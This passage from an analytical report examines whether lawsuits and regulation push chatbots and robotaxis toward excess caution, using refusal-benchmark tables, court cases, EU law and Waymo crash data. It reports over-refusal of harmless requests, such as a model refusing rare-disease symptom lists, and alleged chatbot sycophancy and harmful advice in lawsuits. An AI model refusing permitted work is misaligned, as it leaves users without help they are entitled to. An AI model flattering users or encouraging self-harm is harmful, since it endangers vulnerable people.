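Liability could have an effect here if a company's lawyers ask for a bigger penalty. But colleagues worried about weapons or bad headlines could ask for the same penalty. The finished model would behave the same way in either case, so its refusals alone don't show whose worry prevailed.

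### What current models refuse

In 2024 Cui and colleagues published OR-Bench, a much larger test than XSTest. They had a language model rewrite dangerous requests into harmless ones that still sound dangerous, and collected the most difficult as OR-Bench-Hard. FalseReject is a newer test of the same kind. HarmBench, by contrast, consists of requests that really are harmful.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports the results of running all four tests on six current models in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of requests refused. An answer counted as a refusal only if two other models both classified it as one.

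| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, including its filter | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest has become easy, and developers have had three years to train on questions like these, so its low refusal rates don't show that models can now recognize harmless requests in general. The harder tests deliberately collect harmless requests that models are likely to refuse, so a 27% refusal rate on FalseReject is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get refused.

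Opus 5 has a separate filter that can stop a request before or during the answer. Across all the tests Jordan ran, the filter stopped 794 requests and the model refused 790. About two-thirds of the requests the filter stopped came from the harmless sets. The other models' filters stopped far fewer requests, and the table leaves those out. A company can adjust a filter without retraining the model, so it could make its chatbot more cautious within days of a lawsuit. A new filter could also explain an abrupt change between models, like the one Okonkwo and colleagues found in Claude Fable 5.

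Refusal rates differ a lot between models from the same company. Haiku 4.5 refused 45.2% of the FalseReject requests and Opus 5 only 28.7%, although Anthropic can be sued in the same courts over both. Google's larger model refused more than its smaller one, while OpenAI's larger model refused less. These gaps are hard to explain by a company's general fear of being sued and probably reflect differences in training and ability.

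### Grading the answer instead of the request

A model that can only answer or refuse has to guess what the user intends. Someone caring for a parent and someone planning a poisoning could both ask which medicines are dangerous together.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person asking is a poisoner and an 80% chance that they are a carer. A full answer with doses gains 1 point if it goes to a carer and loses 10 if it goes to a poisoner, so it averages −1.2, which is worse than the 0 for a refusal. An answer that names the combinations to avoid but leaves out the doses might gain 0.7 with a carer and lose 0.5 with a poisoner, so it would average 0.46, which is better than either.

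OpenAI now trains its models to find such answers, which it calls "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that the model first learns from examples that reason about the company's written policies. A grader then scores the model's answer rather than the user's presumed intention. It deducts more points for more dangerous answers and gives credit for both direct help and indirect help, such as a safer alternative.

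OpenAI compared GPT-5, which it trained this way, with its older model o3. GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its remaining mistakes were less serious, and it was considerably more helpful. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI's controlled experiments gave the same result. The method seems to reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals. It hasn't eliminated over-refusal, though, with GPT-5.6 sol at 26.3% on FalseReject.

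A company that cared only about lawsuits might hesitate to let its chatbot give a partial answer instead of a bare refusal, which leaves a plaintiff almost nothing to quote in court.

Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives, which could make needless refusals less frustrating but would not prevent them.

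### What developers tell their models about refusing

According to TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required its model to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI changed the guidelines so that the model should stay in the conversation without encouraging or enabling self-harm. A reasonable argument for the change is that a flat refusal can leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family of a teenager who died, calls the new instructions contradictory and says OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged.

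In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that refusing has downsides and rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. Anthropic also asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm that Claude's behavior could cause the company. This is direct evidence that one developer wants legal exposure to affect what its model does. But the constitution doesn't specify how many refusals should result, and it lists reputational harm alongside legal harm.

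### What American courts have decided

American product liability law covers products, not services, so a chatbot maker's liability depends heavily on whether a chatbot counts as a product. The first important ruling came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed.

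According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the judge treated the app as a product as long as the alleged defect came from its design and not from the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check is clearly part of the design, while a character's remark about death looks more like an expression. A model's general tendency to agree or refuse is harder to classify, because the company designs the training but the output is words.

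Other companies argue that their chatbots aren't products. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", which would defeat the product liability claims if a court accepted it, according to the National Law Review. Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's constantly changing outputs are unsuitable for such claims, as reported in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). Even if these arguments succeeded, families could still sue either company for negligence.

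AI companies may have two other defenses. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot writes its own replies, so this protection may not apply, but the National Law Review predicts that AI companies will claim it. They may also invoke the First Amendment. In Garcia's case, the judge let Character.AI assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

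Garcia's case will not go to a jury. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, allowing 90 days to finalize the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Many of the cases against OpenAI are proceeding together in San Francisco, where the company's legal responsibility was still undecided on December 1, 2026 (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

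Chatbot makers can't tell whether a court will judge them by their age checks, their crisis messages or individual sentences in a conversation. Craswell and Calfee analyzed this kind of uncertainty, under which a company may take too much care or too little.

Defamation law adds a different risk. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue claims that Google's Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault against him (Claims Journal, 2026). Google could reduce this risk by making its chatbot refuse questions about living people or by making its answers more accurate. Adding warnings is easier, and OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 partly because ChatGPT had told users that it could be wrong.

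### What people sue over

Most of these plaintiffs complain about something the chatbot said or failed to prevent. The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, filed in August 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself in April 2025.

Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT, which mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. If those figures are right, the company's software detected the danger, as Uber's test car eventually did in Tempe, but didn't respond adequately.

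OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death by suicide of a teenager, Adam. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it. Whether or not this defense succeeds, the case shows other developers that adding a crisis message won't necessarily keep them out of court.

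The Raines want a court to make ChatGPT more cautious by ordering mandatory age verification, parental controls, and an automatic end to any conversation that discusses methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025). The automatic cutoff might save lives, but it would also stop conversations with nurses, novelists and worried parents who discuss these methods for harmless reasons.

Some people have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. One couple says it designed a schedule for their daughter, who had epilepsy, to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A man says its advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). A refusal might have prevented both injuries, but so might a firm recommendation to see a doctor.

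In another case, a woman says ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions and produced false clinical reports that he used against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the court kept the man's account blocked. Her lawyers complained that OpenAI had taken months to act. After a shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If courts reject that answer, companies may watch users more closely and report some of them to the police, without refusing more requests than they do now.

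State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI falsely advertised its products as safe. The examples of unsafe behavior include encouraging suicide and violence and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states also accuse the company of making its models sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree) to keep people using them.

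These are mostly consumer protection suits, which a state can bring without representing an injured person. OpenAI could answer the main charge by making more modest claims about safety, without changing the model. A chatbot can also be less sycophantic without refusing to answer, for example by telling someone that a suspicion is probably mistaken.

### State laws and the European directive

Some states now regulate what chatbots do in a crisis. California's 2025 law requires chatbot platforms to remind users that they aren't talking to a person, prevent self-harm content and direct people to crisis centers where necessary, according to Lawyer Ex Machina's *Personalized Algorithmic Pricing* (2025). People injured by a violation can sue for damages, so the law combines regulation with liability. New York requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring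 users to help.

In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. That ban is enough to explain why a chatbot would refuse to act as a therapist in Illinois, even if its maker does not fear being sued by an injured patient.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product, a question American courts have not settled. It covers personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, which matters a great deal for chatbots. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries without proof of fault, but not for money the agent loses. A person injured by following a chatbot's bad medical advice may therefore have a claim under the directive, but not one who loses money by following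 its bad tax advice.

It is uncertain whether the directive covers a chatbot's answers because, under its recitals, information is not a product. A faulty chatbot is software, but a company can argue that a particular answer is only information, like a passage in an e-book. European courts will have to draw their own line between software and information, which resembles the line between design and expression in Garcia's case.

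Under the directive, a manufacturer can also be liable after a sale for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) adds that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage disappears. Member states were supposed to write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026, but by December 4 the Austrian government had not sent parliament a bill. The EU has also withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with one of the proposal's supporters.

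### Lawsuits and product changes in order

Placing the lawsuits next to the changes in chatbots gives some idea of what prompted what.

| Date | Lawsuits and laws | Changes to chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | | OpenAI's guidelines call for refusing self-harm conversations |
| May 2024 | | OpenAI tells its model to stay in such conversations |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | |
| February 2025 | | OpenAI loosens its self-harm rules again, according to the Raines |
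| April 2025 | | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that users found too flattering |
| May 2025 | Most of Garcia's claims survive | |
| Early August 2025 | Illinois bans AI therapy | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with safe completions and less sycophancy |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises better crisis safeguards |
| September 2025 | Federal regulators question chatbot companies about children | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
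| October 2025 | California passes its chatbot law | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with Garcia | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
| June to October 2026 | Nine states sue OpenAI | |

If the Raines are right, Garcia's suit didn't make OpenAI more cautious about self-harm. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) describes their claim that OpenAI weakened its protocols in February 2025, two months before Adam's death and four months after Garcia's suit against a competitor became public. OpenAI may have thought that a general assistant had little in common with an app for talking to invented characters.

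The crisis safeguards that OpenAI announced in August 2025, on the day the Raines sued, are the change most closely linked to a lawsuit. They included stronger protection in long conversations and better ways to calm users in crisis. OpenAI attributed the timing to recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The suit and the press coverage arrived together, so it's hard to separate the fear of damages from the fear of bad publicity. GPT-5 had already reduced sycophancy earlier that month, but complaints from ordinary users in April are a more likely reason for that.

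Character.AI made the most drastic change when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It cited news reports and questions from regulators. That explanation isn't conclusive, because a company defending several lawsuits would be unwise to say that they had caused the change. But the timing fits the explanation reasonably well, since the change came within weeks of the regulators' questions and a year after Garcia sued.

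Companies can also respond by changing their terms. In October 2025 OpenAI published revised usage rules that barred people from using its services for tailored medical or legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Journalists reported that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice, but OpenAI said that the restriction wasn't new and that the model's behavior hadn't changed. Such rules move responsibility to the customer, much as Mercedes' contract does, and make the company look more cautious without changing the product.

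Someone would have to run the same test repeatedly to measure how many harmless requests a chatbot refused before and after each event, because a table of dates can't show this. Jordan's figures could serve as the "before" measurement for the European directive. Five of the six models in the table can change without a new name, while GPT-5 mini is a fixed version. If refusals of medical questions rose in those five in early 2027 but not in GPT-5 mini, the test would not be the cause.

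The researcher would still need to rule out other changes during the same months. Comparing Austria with countries that adopted the directive on time might help, but only if companies run different settings in different countries. Comparing medical and financial questions is more promising, because the directive covers injuries but not lost money. If liability were the cause, refusals should rise more for medical questions than for financial ones.

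### Why lawsuits could push either way

As with needless braking, people rarely sue over a needless refusal. Taken alone, this should make companies too cautious.

The Raine case could also make overcautious rules harder to remove. OpenAI had replaced a blunt refusal with a more flexible instruction, and the family's lawyers now present that change as the removal of a safeguard. Other developers may keep a bad rule because deleting it would look reckless if an accident followed.

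Competition pushes the other way, because a refused user can put the same question to another chatbot within seconds. In a hypothetical example, a company has 50 million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and needless refusals drive away 1% of them. The company would lose $120 million in revenue every year, and each year's loss would be about half the Benavides verdict.

The plaintiffs believe competition has influenced OpenAI more than fear of lawsuits. The Raines say the company rushed the release of GPT-4o to compete with Google, making proper safety testing impossible. The states accuse it of using flattery to keep people talking. If they are right, OpenAI was too bold at the time, and some extra caution prompted by lawsuits would have been an improvement.

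Small organizations may react more strongly. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites a health nonprofit whose chatbot for people with eating disorders gave harmful dieting tips. The nonprofit had no subscriptions to lose and shut the chatbot down immediately. Embarrassment alone may have been enough reason to do so.

### Refusals and lawsuits concern different subjects

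*HealMed* found that OpenAI and Google models rarely refused medical questions, and never in English or German. If fear of lawsuits determined how often chatbots refuse, they should refuse most on the subjects people sue over, which include medical advice. The highest refusal rates were GPT-4o's 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. OpenAI is being sued in American courts, where most plaintiffs chat in English, so a weaker grasp of Swahili and Zulu is a more natural explanation for those refusals than liability. However, most of these models came out before the medical lawsuits, and newer ones might behave differently.

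Refusals are far more common in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions about biological research 91.7% of the time. The test had only 12 benign questions, each asked five times, but the rate is too high to be an accident. Anthropic has said its filters on such subjects are meant to protect against biological and chemical weapons. None of the lawsuits described here involves such a weapon. Anthropic could still fear having to pay damages after an attack. But an attack could easily do more harm than the company could pay for, and Shavell's work on judgment-proof companies implies that extra liability beyond that point has little effect.

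Amazon's Nova Pro, by contrast, refused 0.6% of all the questions in the same test, risky and benign. Amazon is subject to the same American law as Anthropic and has much more money for a plaintiff to collect. Framing the questions differently raised Nova Pro's refusal rate to 86.7%. Refusal rates therefore varied greatly with the company and the wording while the law stayed the same.

Legal pressure more plausibly explains the restrictions on minors. The Raines asked for age checks and parental controls, and OpenAI introduced both within five months. Regulators and legislators wanted similar measures, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change. The age checks also mistake some adults for teenagers. If that happens to 2% of a chatbot's 500 million adult users, 10 million adults will get the restricted version until they prove their age.

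## Does the added caution help or harm users overall?

Extra caution directly causes delay, discomfort, rear-end crashes and unanswered questions. It may also lead people to give up on the cautious system and turn to something more dangerous, which affects whether the caution is worth having.

The added caution often helps some people and harms others, so the table lists three groups separately. "Non-users" here means people who would use the system if it were quicker, more helpful or available where they live.

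| Group | Extra caution in a robotaxi | Extra caution in a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Fewer crashes, slower trips | Fewer harmful answers, more unanswered questions |
| Bystanders | Less chance of being hit, more time stuck in traffic | Protection from people who would misuse an answer |
| Non-users | Drive themselves or miss the trip | Ask a less reliable source, or nobody |

Some non-users have no good alternative to automated vehicles. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026, an official of the National Federation of the Blind of Texas said it meant greater independence for blind riders. If caution delays a launch like that one, blind people can't drive themselves instead.

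### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on city streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

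In March 2026, with about 170 million miles, Waymo had put the reduction in serious crashes at 92%.

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary a lot within a city. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

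Waymo's percentages imply that only three of its crashes caused a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, luck has a large effect on the estimated reduction. If the human figure is right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%. The estimate for all injury crashes is more precise. Waymo had 183, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and the interval is roughly 79% to 85%.

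*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded IIHS, reached a similar result by another method. The researchers read the crash reports that robotaxi companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described tiny scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

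The two comparisons differ most over San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS researchers' is 1.27. Waymo's figure allows for unreported crashes, but most of the gap probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use and the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark and would still be 47% lower than the IIHS researchers' benchmark.

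### What critics say about the record

Both benchmarks include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so neither can show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person. They also include old cars without modern safety features. Waymo addresses this second limitation in a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

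Another objection, from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, is that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so miles driven by earlier versions may be a poor guide to the cars now on the road (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Fatal crashes are too rare to judge separately. At the human rate in the IIHS study, people would have had only about six in 271 million miles.

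Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. Nearly half the Waymos in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole improvement, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and a Waymo's airbags work whether or not anyone is inside.

Empty miles weaken Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury. That figure depends on the assumption that people would otherwise have driven every mile the robotaxis drove. If 40% of the miles were empty, and the passengers would otherwise have driven their own cars, people would have driven 163 million miles and had about 615 injury crashes. The saving would then be about 430 crashes, which is still a large benefit but only about half the advertised one.

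The record also gives some idea of one direct harm of hesitation, which is being hit from behind. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but its front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below, at 88 against a benchmark of 169. Front-to-rear crashes include both hitting another vehicle and being hit, and the IIHS study separated the two. Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, though the second figure could be anywhere from 65% less to 3% more.

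If Waymo's cars were the ones hit in nearly all of their 88 crashes, that total would roughly match the number for human drivers, which should be about half of 169. As in the earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, there is no sign of many extra crashes from behind, though hesitant driving might be preventing a bigger improvement.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't justify every cautious habit

Robotaxis have no driver who might be drunk or texting, and Waymo designs its vehicles to obey speed limits. These differences, rather than long waits at junctions, might explain most of the safety improvement over human drivers. A passenger who values Waymo's safety record can still reasonably complain about the waits.

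Suppose one cautious habit adds a minute to every trip. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so passengers would lose about 433,000 hours a year, worth $8.7 million at $20 an hour. If an injury crash costs $200,000 on average, the habit has to prevent 43 of them a year to be worthwhile.

At its mileage in the spring of 2026, Waymo would have about 136 injury crashes a year. The habit would therefore have to prevent nearly a quarter of the crashes that would happen without it. A major improvement in braking could plausibly do that, but waiting a little longer at every junction is less likely to. As the cars get safer, each additional cautious habit has fewer crashes left to prevent.

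Waymo's move to more assertive driving, obvious in San Francisco by December 2025, provides a rough test. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's published figures show 27 injury crashes over 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 up to March.

Waymo's injury rate fell after it gave up its older, more hesitant driving style. Chance could explain the drop, and the software was probably improving in other ways. The figures also leave out dangerous driving that injured nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus. But if the hesitant style had been preventing many injuries, the rate should have risen without it. Some of that caution was probably excessive, at least on city streets.

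### When passengers go back to driving

Caution can also cause injuries if slower trips lead some passengers to drive themselves instead. Suppose a more cautious setting cuts Waymo's injury crashes by a tenth, from 0.67 to 0.60 per million miles. Human drivers average 3.77, so the safety gain disappears once 2.2% of the miles go back to them.

Whether the added caution helps users overall depends on what people switch to. If they choose human drivers who crash half as often as average, the safety gain lasts until 5.4% of miles have shifted to those drivers. If they take a train, they may lose no safety.

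Passengers who keep riding are safer under the cautious setting, even when total injuries rise. The extra injuries fall on those who stopped riding and on the people they hit. This is the replacement problem again, because Waymo doesn't pay when a former passenger crashes their own car.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The same problem arises on a larger scale when caution delays the launch of automated cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by two RAND researchers, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, that compares road deaths in the United States under an early launch and a late one.

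| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about adoption, improvement and how much people drive. Launching early saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* says the full report also tested waiting for cars that were 75% safer, and found that this wait also led to more deaths in the long term.

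An early launch saves more lives than a later one mainly because it brings forward the years when automated cars are widely used and much safer than human drivers. Very little of the benefit comes from the first cars, which are only slightly safer. If human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, automated cars that drive 5% of the miles and are 10% safer would save 200 lives a year. Once they drive half the miles and are 90% safer, they would save 18,000.

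The case for an early launch depends heavily on the assumptions that cars improve faster when more people use them, because the software learns from experience on the road, and that people keep buying them after the inevitable crashes. A model in which cars start out safer than human drivers, keep improving and keep selling will nearly always favor an early launch, so agreement among 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it seems.

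Kalra recognized that a backlash against a crash by even a fairly safe car could halt the industry. She thought the right time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. Her husband was a co-founder of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that he had no influence on the work.

Her worry about a backlash was well founded. Teoh and colleagues say that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down robotaxi programs. One was Uber's crash in Tempe. In the other, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023. Caution that prevents a crash like that can do far more good than preventing the injury alone, because it also keeps the service available to future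 passengers.

The assumption that automated cars need mass use to become much safer looks weaker. Waymo's cars already have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, even though their driverless miles to date are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. There was therefore less reason to sell cars that were only 10% better than human drivers.

Delaying cars as safe as today's Waymos is harder to defend, because they are much more than 10% safer. From April to June 2026, Waymo had about 134 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Pausing the whole service for those three months would have caused about that many extra injury crashes if people had driven all those miles instead. Excluding miles driven without passengers, the number would be smaller but still substantial.

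### What happens after a chatbot refuses

The evidence on chatbots is much weaker. In lawsuits, people allege that a chatbot's answer hurt them, including a man who blames ChatGPT for delaying his treatment for a pulmonary embolism. Even if all these allegations are true, they don't show how often such answers cause harm. Refusal tests give precise counts of refusals, but the questions come from researchers rather than patients, so the tests don't show whether refusals harm real users.

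Claude Fable 5 refused almost every list of rare-disease symptoms, which could delay a diagnosis if a doctor relied on that model. A doctor who then tried GPT-5, which refused none of the lists, might lose only a minute. But a patient who doesn't know that other models behave differently might give up.

A refused user can also rephrase the question or explain why they are asking. This may help, as added background did in the test of spoken requests. But refusal tests can't measure how many people would do this, or how many would instead ask a doctor, search the web or guess.

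A company could test whether the added caution helps or harms users by running a trial on a low-risk health topic. It could randomly choose some users to get answers that its filter would normally block and leave the filter on for the rest. A week later, it could ask both groups what they had learned, from whom, and what they did about it, and a doctor could check whether the information was right. Counting only the users who came back to the chatbot would miss the ones who got bad advice elsewhere.

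Someone in a crisis may need more than a refusal or a referral. If OpenAI's account is right, Adam Raine kept using ChatGPT after it had directed him to seek help many times, so the number of those messages is little evidence of whether they protected him. A complete refusal might have led him to talk to someone or left him more alone, and one case can't show which outcome is more common.

### How the balance changes for a medical filter

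Suppose a million people ask which medicines are dangerous together, as in the earlier example, and 100 of them plan to poison someone. A filter that stops 95 of those 100 and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would refuse about 10,100 people, and 99% of those refusals would be false alarms.

Now suppose that refusing a would-be poisoner prevents $1,000 of harm on average, since many would never have acted. The cost of refusing a carer depends on what the carer does next. Asking another reliable chatbot costs $1 of time, waiting to see a pharmacist costs $20, and guessing leads to $150 of harm on average. The table shows the net benefit of 10,000 refusals.

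| What refused carers do | 90% false alarms | 99% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ask another reliable chatbot | +$991,000 | +$90,100 |
| Wait to see a pharmacist | +$820,000 | −$98,000 |
| Guess | −$350,000 | −$1,385,000 |

If carers wait for a pharmacist, the filter is worthwhile when 90% of its alarms are false but harmful when 99% are. Better recognition could turn a harmful filter into a worthwhile one. If the filter wrongly stopped 0.1% of carers instead of 1%, the share of false alarms would fall to about 91%, without letting any more poisoners through.

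The first row is probably too favorable to the filter, because a poisoner can switch chatbots too. If nine in ten do so and get the answer, refusing a poisoner prevents only $100 of harm on average. At 99% false alarms, 10,000 refusals would then prevent $10,000 of harm and cost carers $9,900, so the filter would have almost no net effect. When switching is easy, needless refusals do less harm, but refusing poisoners also prevents less.

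In this example, the carers bear nearly all the harm from the filter, while the people who might have been poisoned benefit. A filter can therefore benefit society while harming the chatbot's users. With self-harm, a refusal may protect the same user who is denied an answer.

### Which systems the evidence can judge

Waymo's service on city streets is the clearest case. Its passengers and the people around its cars are much safer than they would be with average human drivers, and pedestrian injury crashes are 93% below the human benchmark. Delays would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh that safety benefit. These results support the service as a whole, but the evidence on assertive driving suggests that passengers gained when Waymo made its cars somewhat less cautious.

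That judgment doesn't extend to freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out, or to unfamiliar places. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Nor does it extend to other robotaxi companies, which publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate their crash rates properly.

For ordinary cars, the evidence supports having automatic braking but can't settle how sensitive it should be.

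For chatbots, the answer depends on the subject. Claude Fable 5's refusals on rare diseases almost certainly harm users, because a model that refuses nearly everything is hardly separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. On self-harm, a wrong answer and a needless refusal could both do very serious harm, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which does more.

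## Which rules would keep the incentive for safety without the excess?

In the braking formula, a company chooses the efficient threshold when it bears the same share of crash losses as of false-alarm costs. Lawmakers can equalize the shares by making the company bear more of the false-alarm costs or less of the crash losses. Most reform proposals change who pays for crashes, and few deal with false alarms directly.

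An ordinary crash helps to compare the rules. A robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow, and a driver following slightly too closely runs into it. The driver has $3,000 in medical costs and $5,000 in car damage, and the robotaxi needs $4,000 in repairs. American courts usually presume that the rear driver was at fault, so the robotaxi company may pay the driver nothing and even recover its $4,000.

### Paying damages to the state

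*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell 2019) proposes that manufacturers be strictly liable for the harm their cars do to others, but pay damages to the state instead of the victims.

Suppose two automated cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the crash costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability, each manufacturer pays the other car's owner $25,000 and recovers the money from its own customers through a fee per mile. The owners get their losses back but pay the fee, so each side bears only $25,000, the same as with no liability. Under either rule, customers buy too little safety and travel too much. If the manufacturers pay the state instead, each owner bears a $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000 through the fee, so each side faces the full $50,000.

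In this model, ordinary strict liability therefore makes manufacturers too careless rather than too cautious. But the result depends on both sides suffering similar losses. When a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist suffers nearly all the harm, and a strictly liable manufacturer already pays for nearly all of it. Like the other formal models, this one also leaves out needless braking.

In the robotaxi crash, the company would pay the state $8,000 and bear its own $4,000 of repairs. The driver would pay the state $4,000 and bear $8,000 of their own losses. Each would therefore lose the full $12,000, which gives the company a reason to stop braking for shadows and the driver a reason to keep a safe distance. The company would still pay no damages for needless stops that only delay or jolt people.

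Victims would get no compensation from the other side. Shavell replies that people can insure themselves, which costs less than compensating them through lawsuits. That works well for car owners, who mostly have insurance already, but poorly for a cyclist without cover for lost wages. The people in a crash could also save money by hiding it, but automated cars record their movements, and the state could require companies to report crashes.

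### Making manufacturers pay for every injury

Abraham and Rabin, in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would compensate victims much more generously. According to Jotwell, they would keep the present rules until highly automated vehicles make up 25% of vehicles on the road. A fund financed by manufacturers would then pay for all bodily injuries arising from the operation of these vehicles, even if the victim could not prove a defect.

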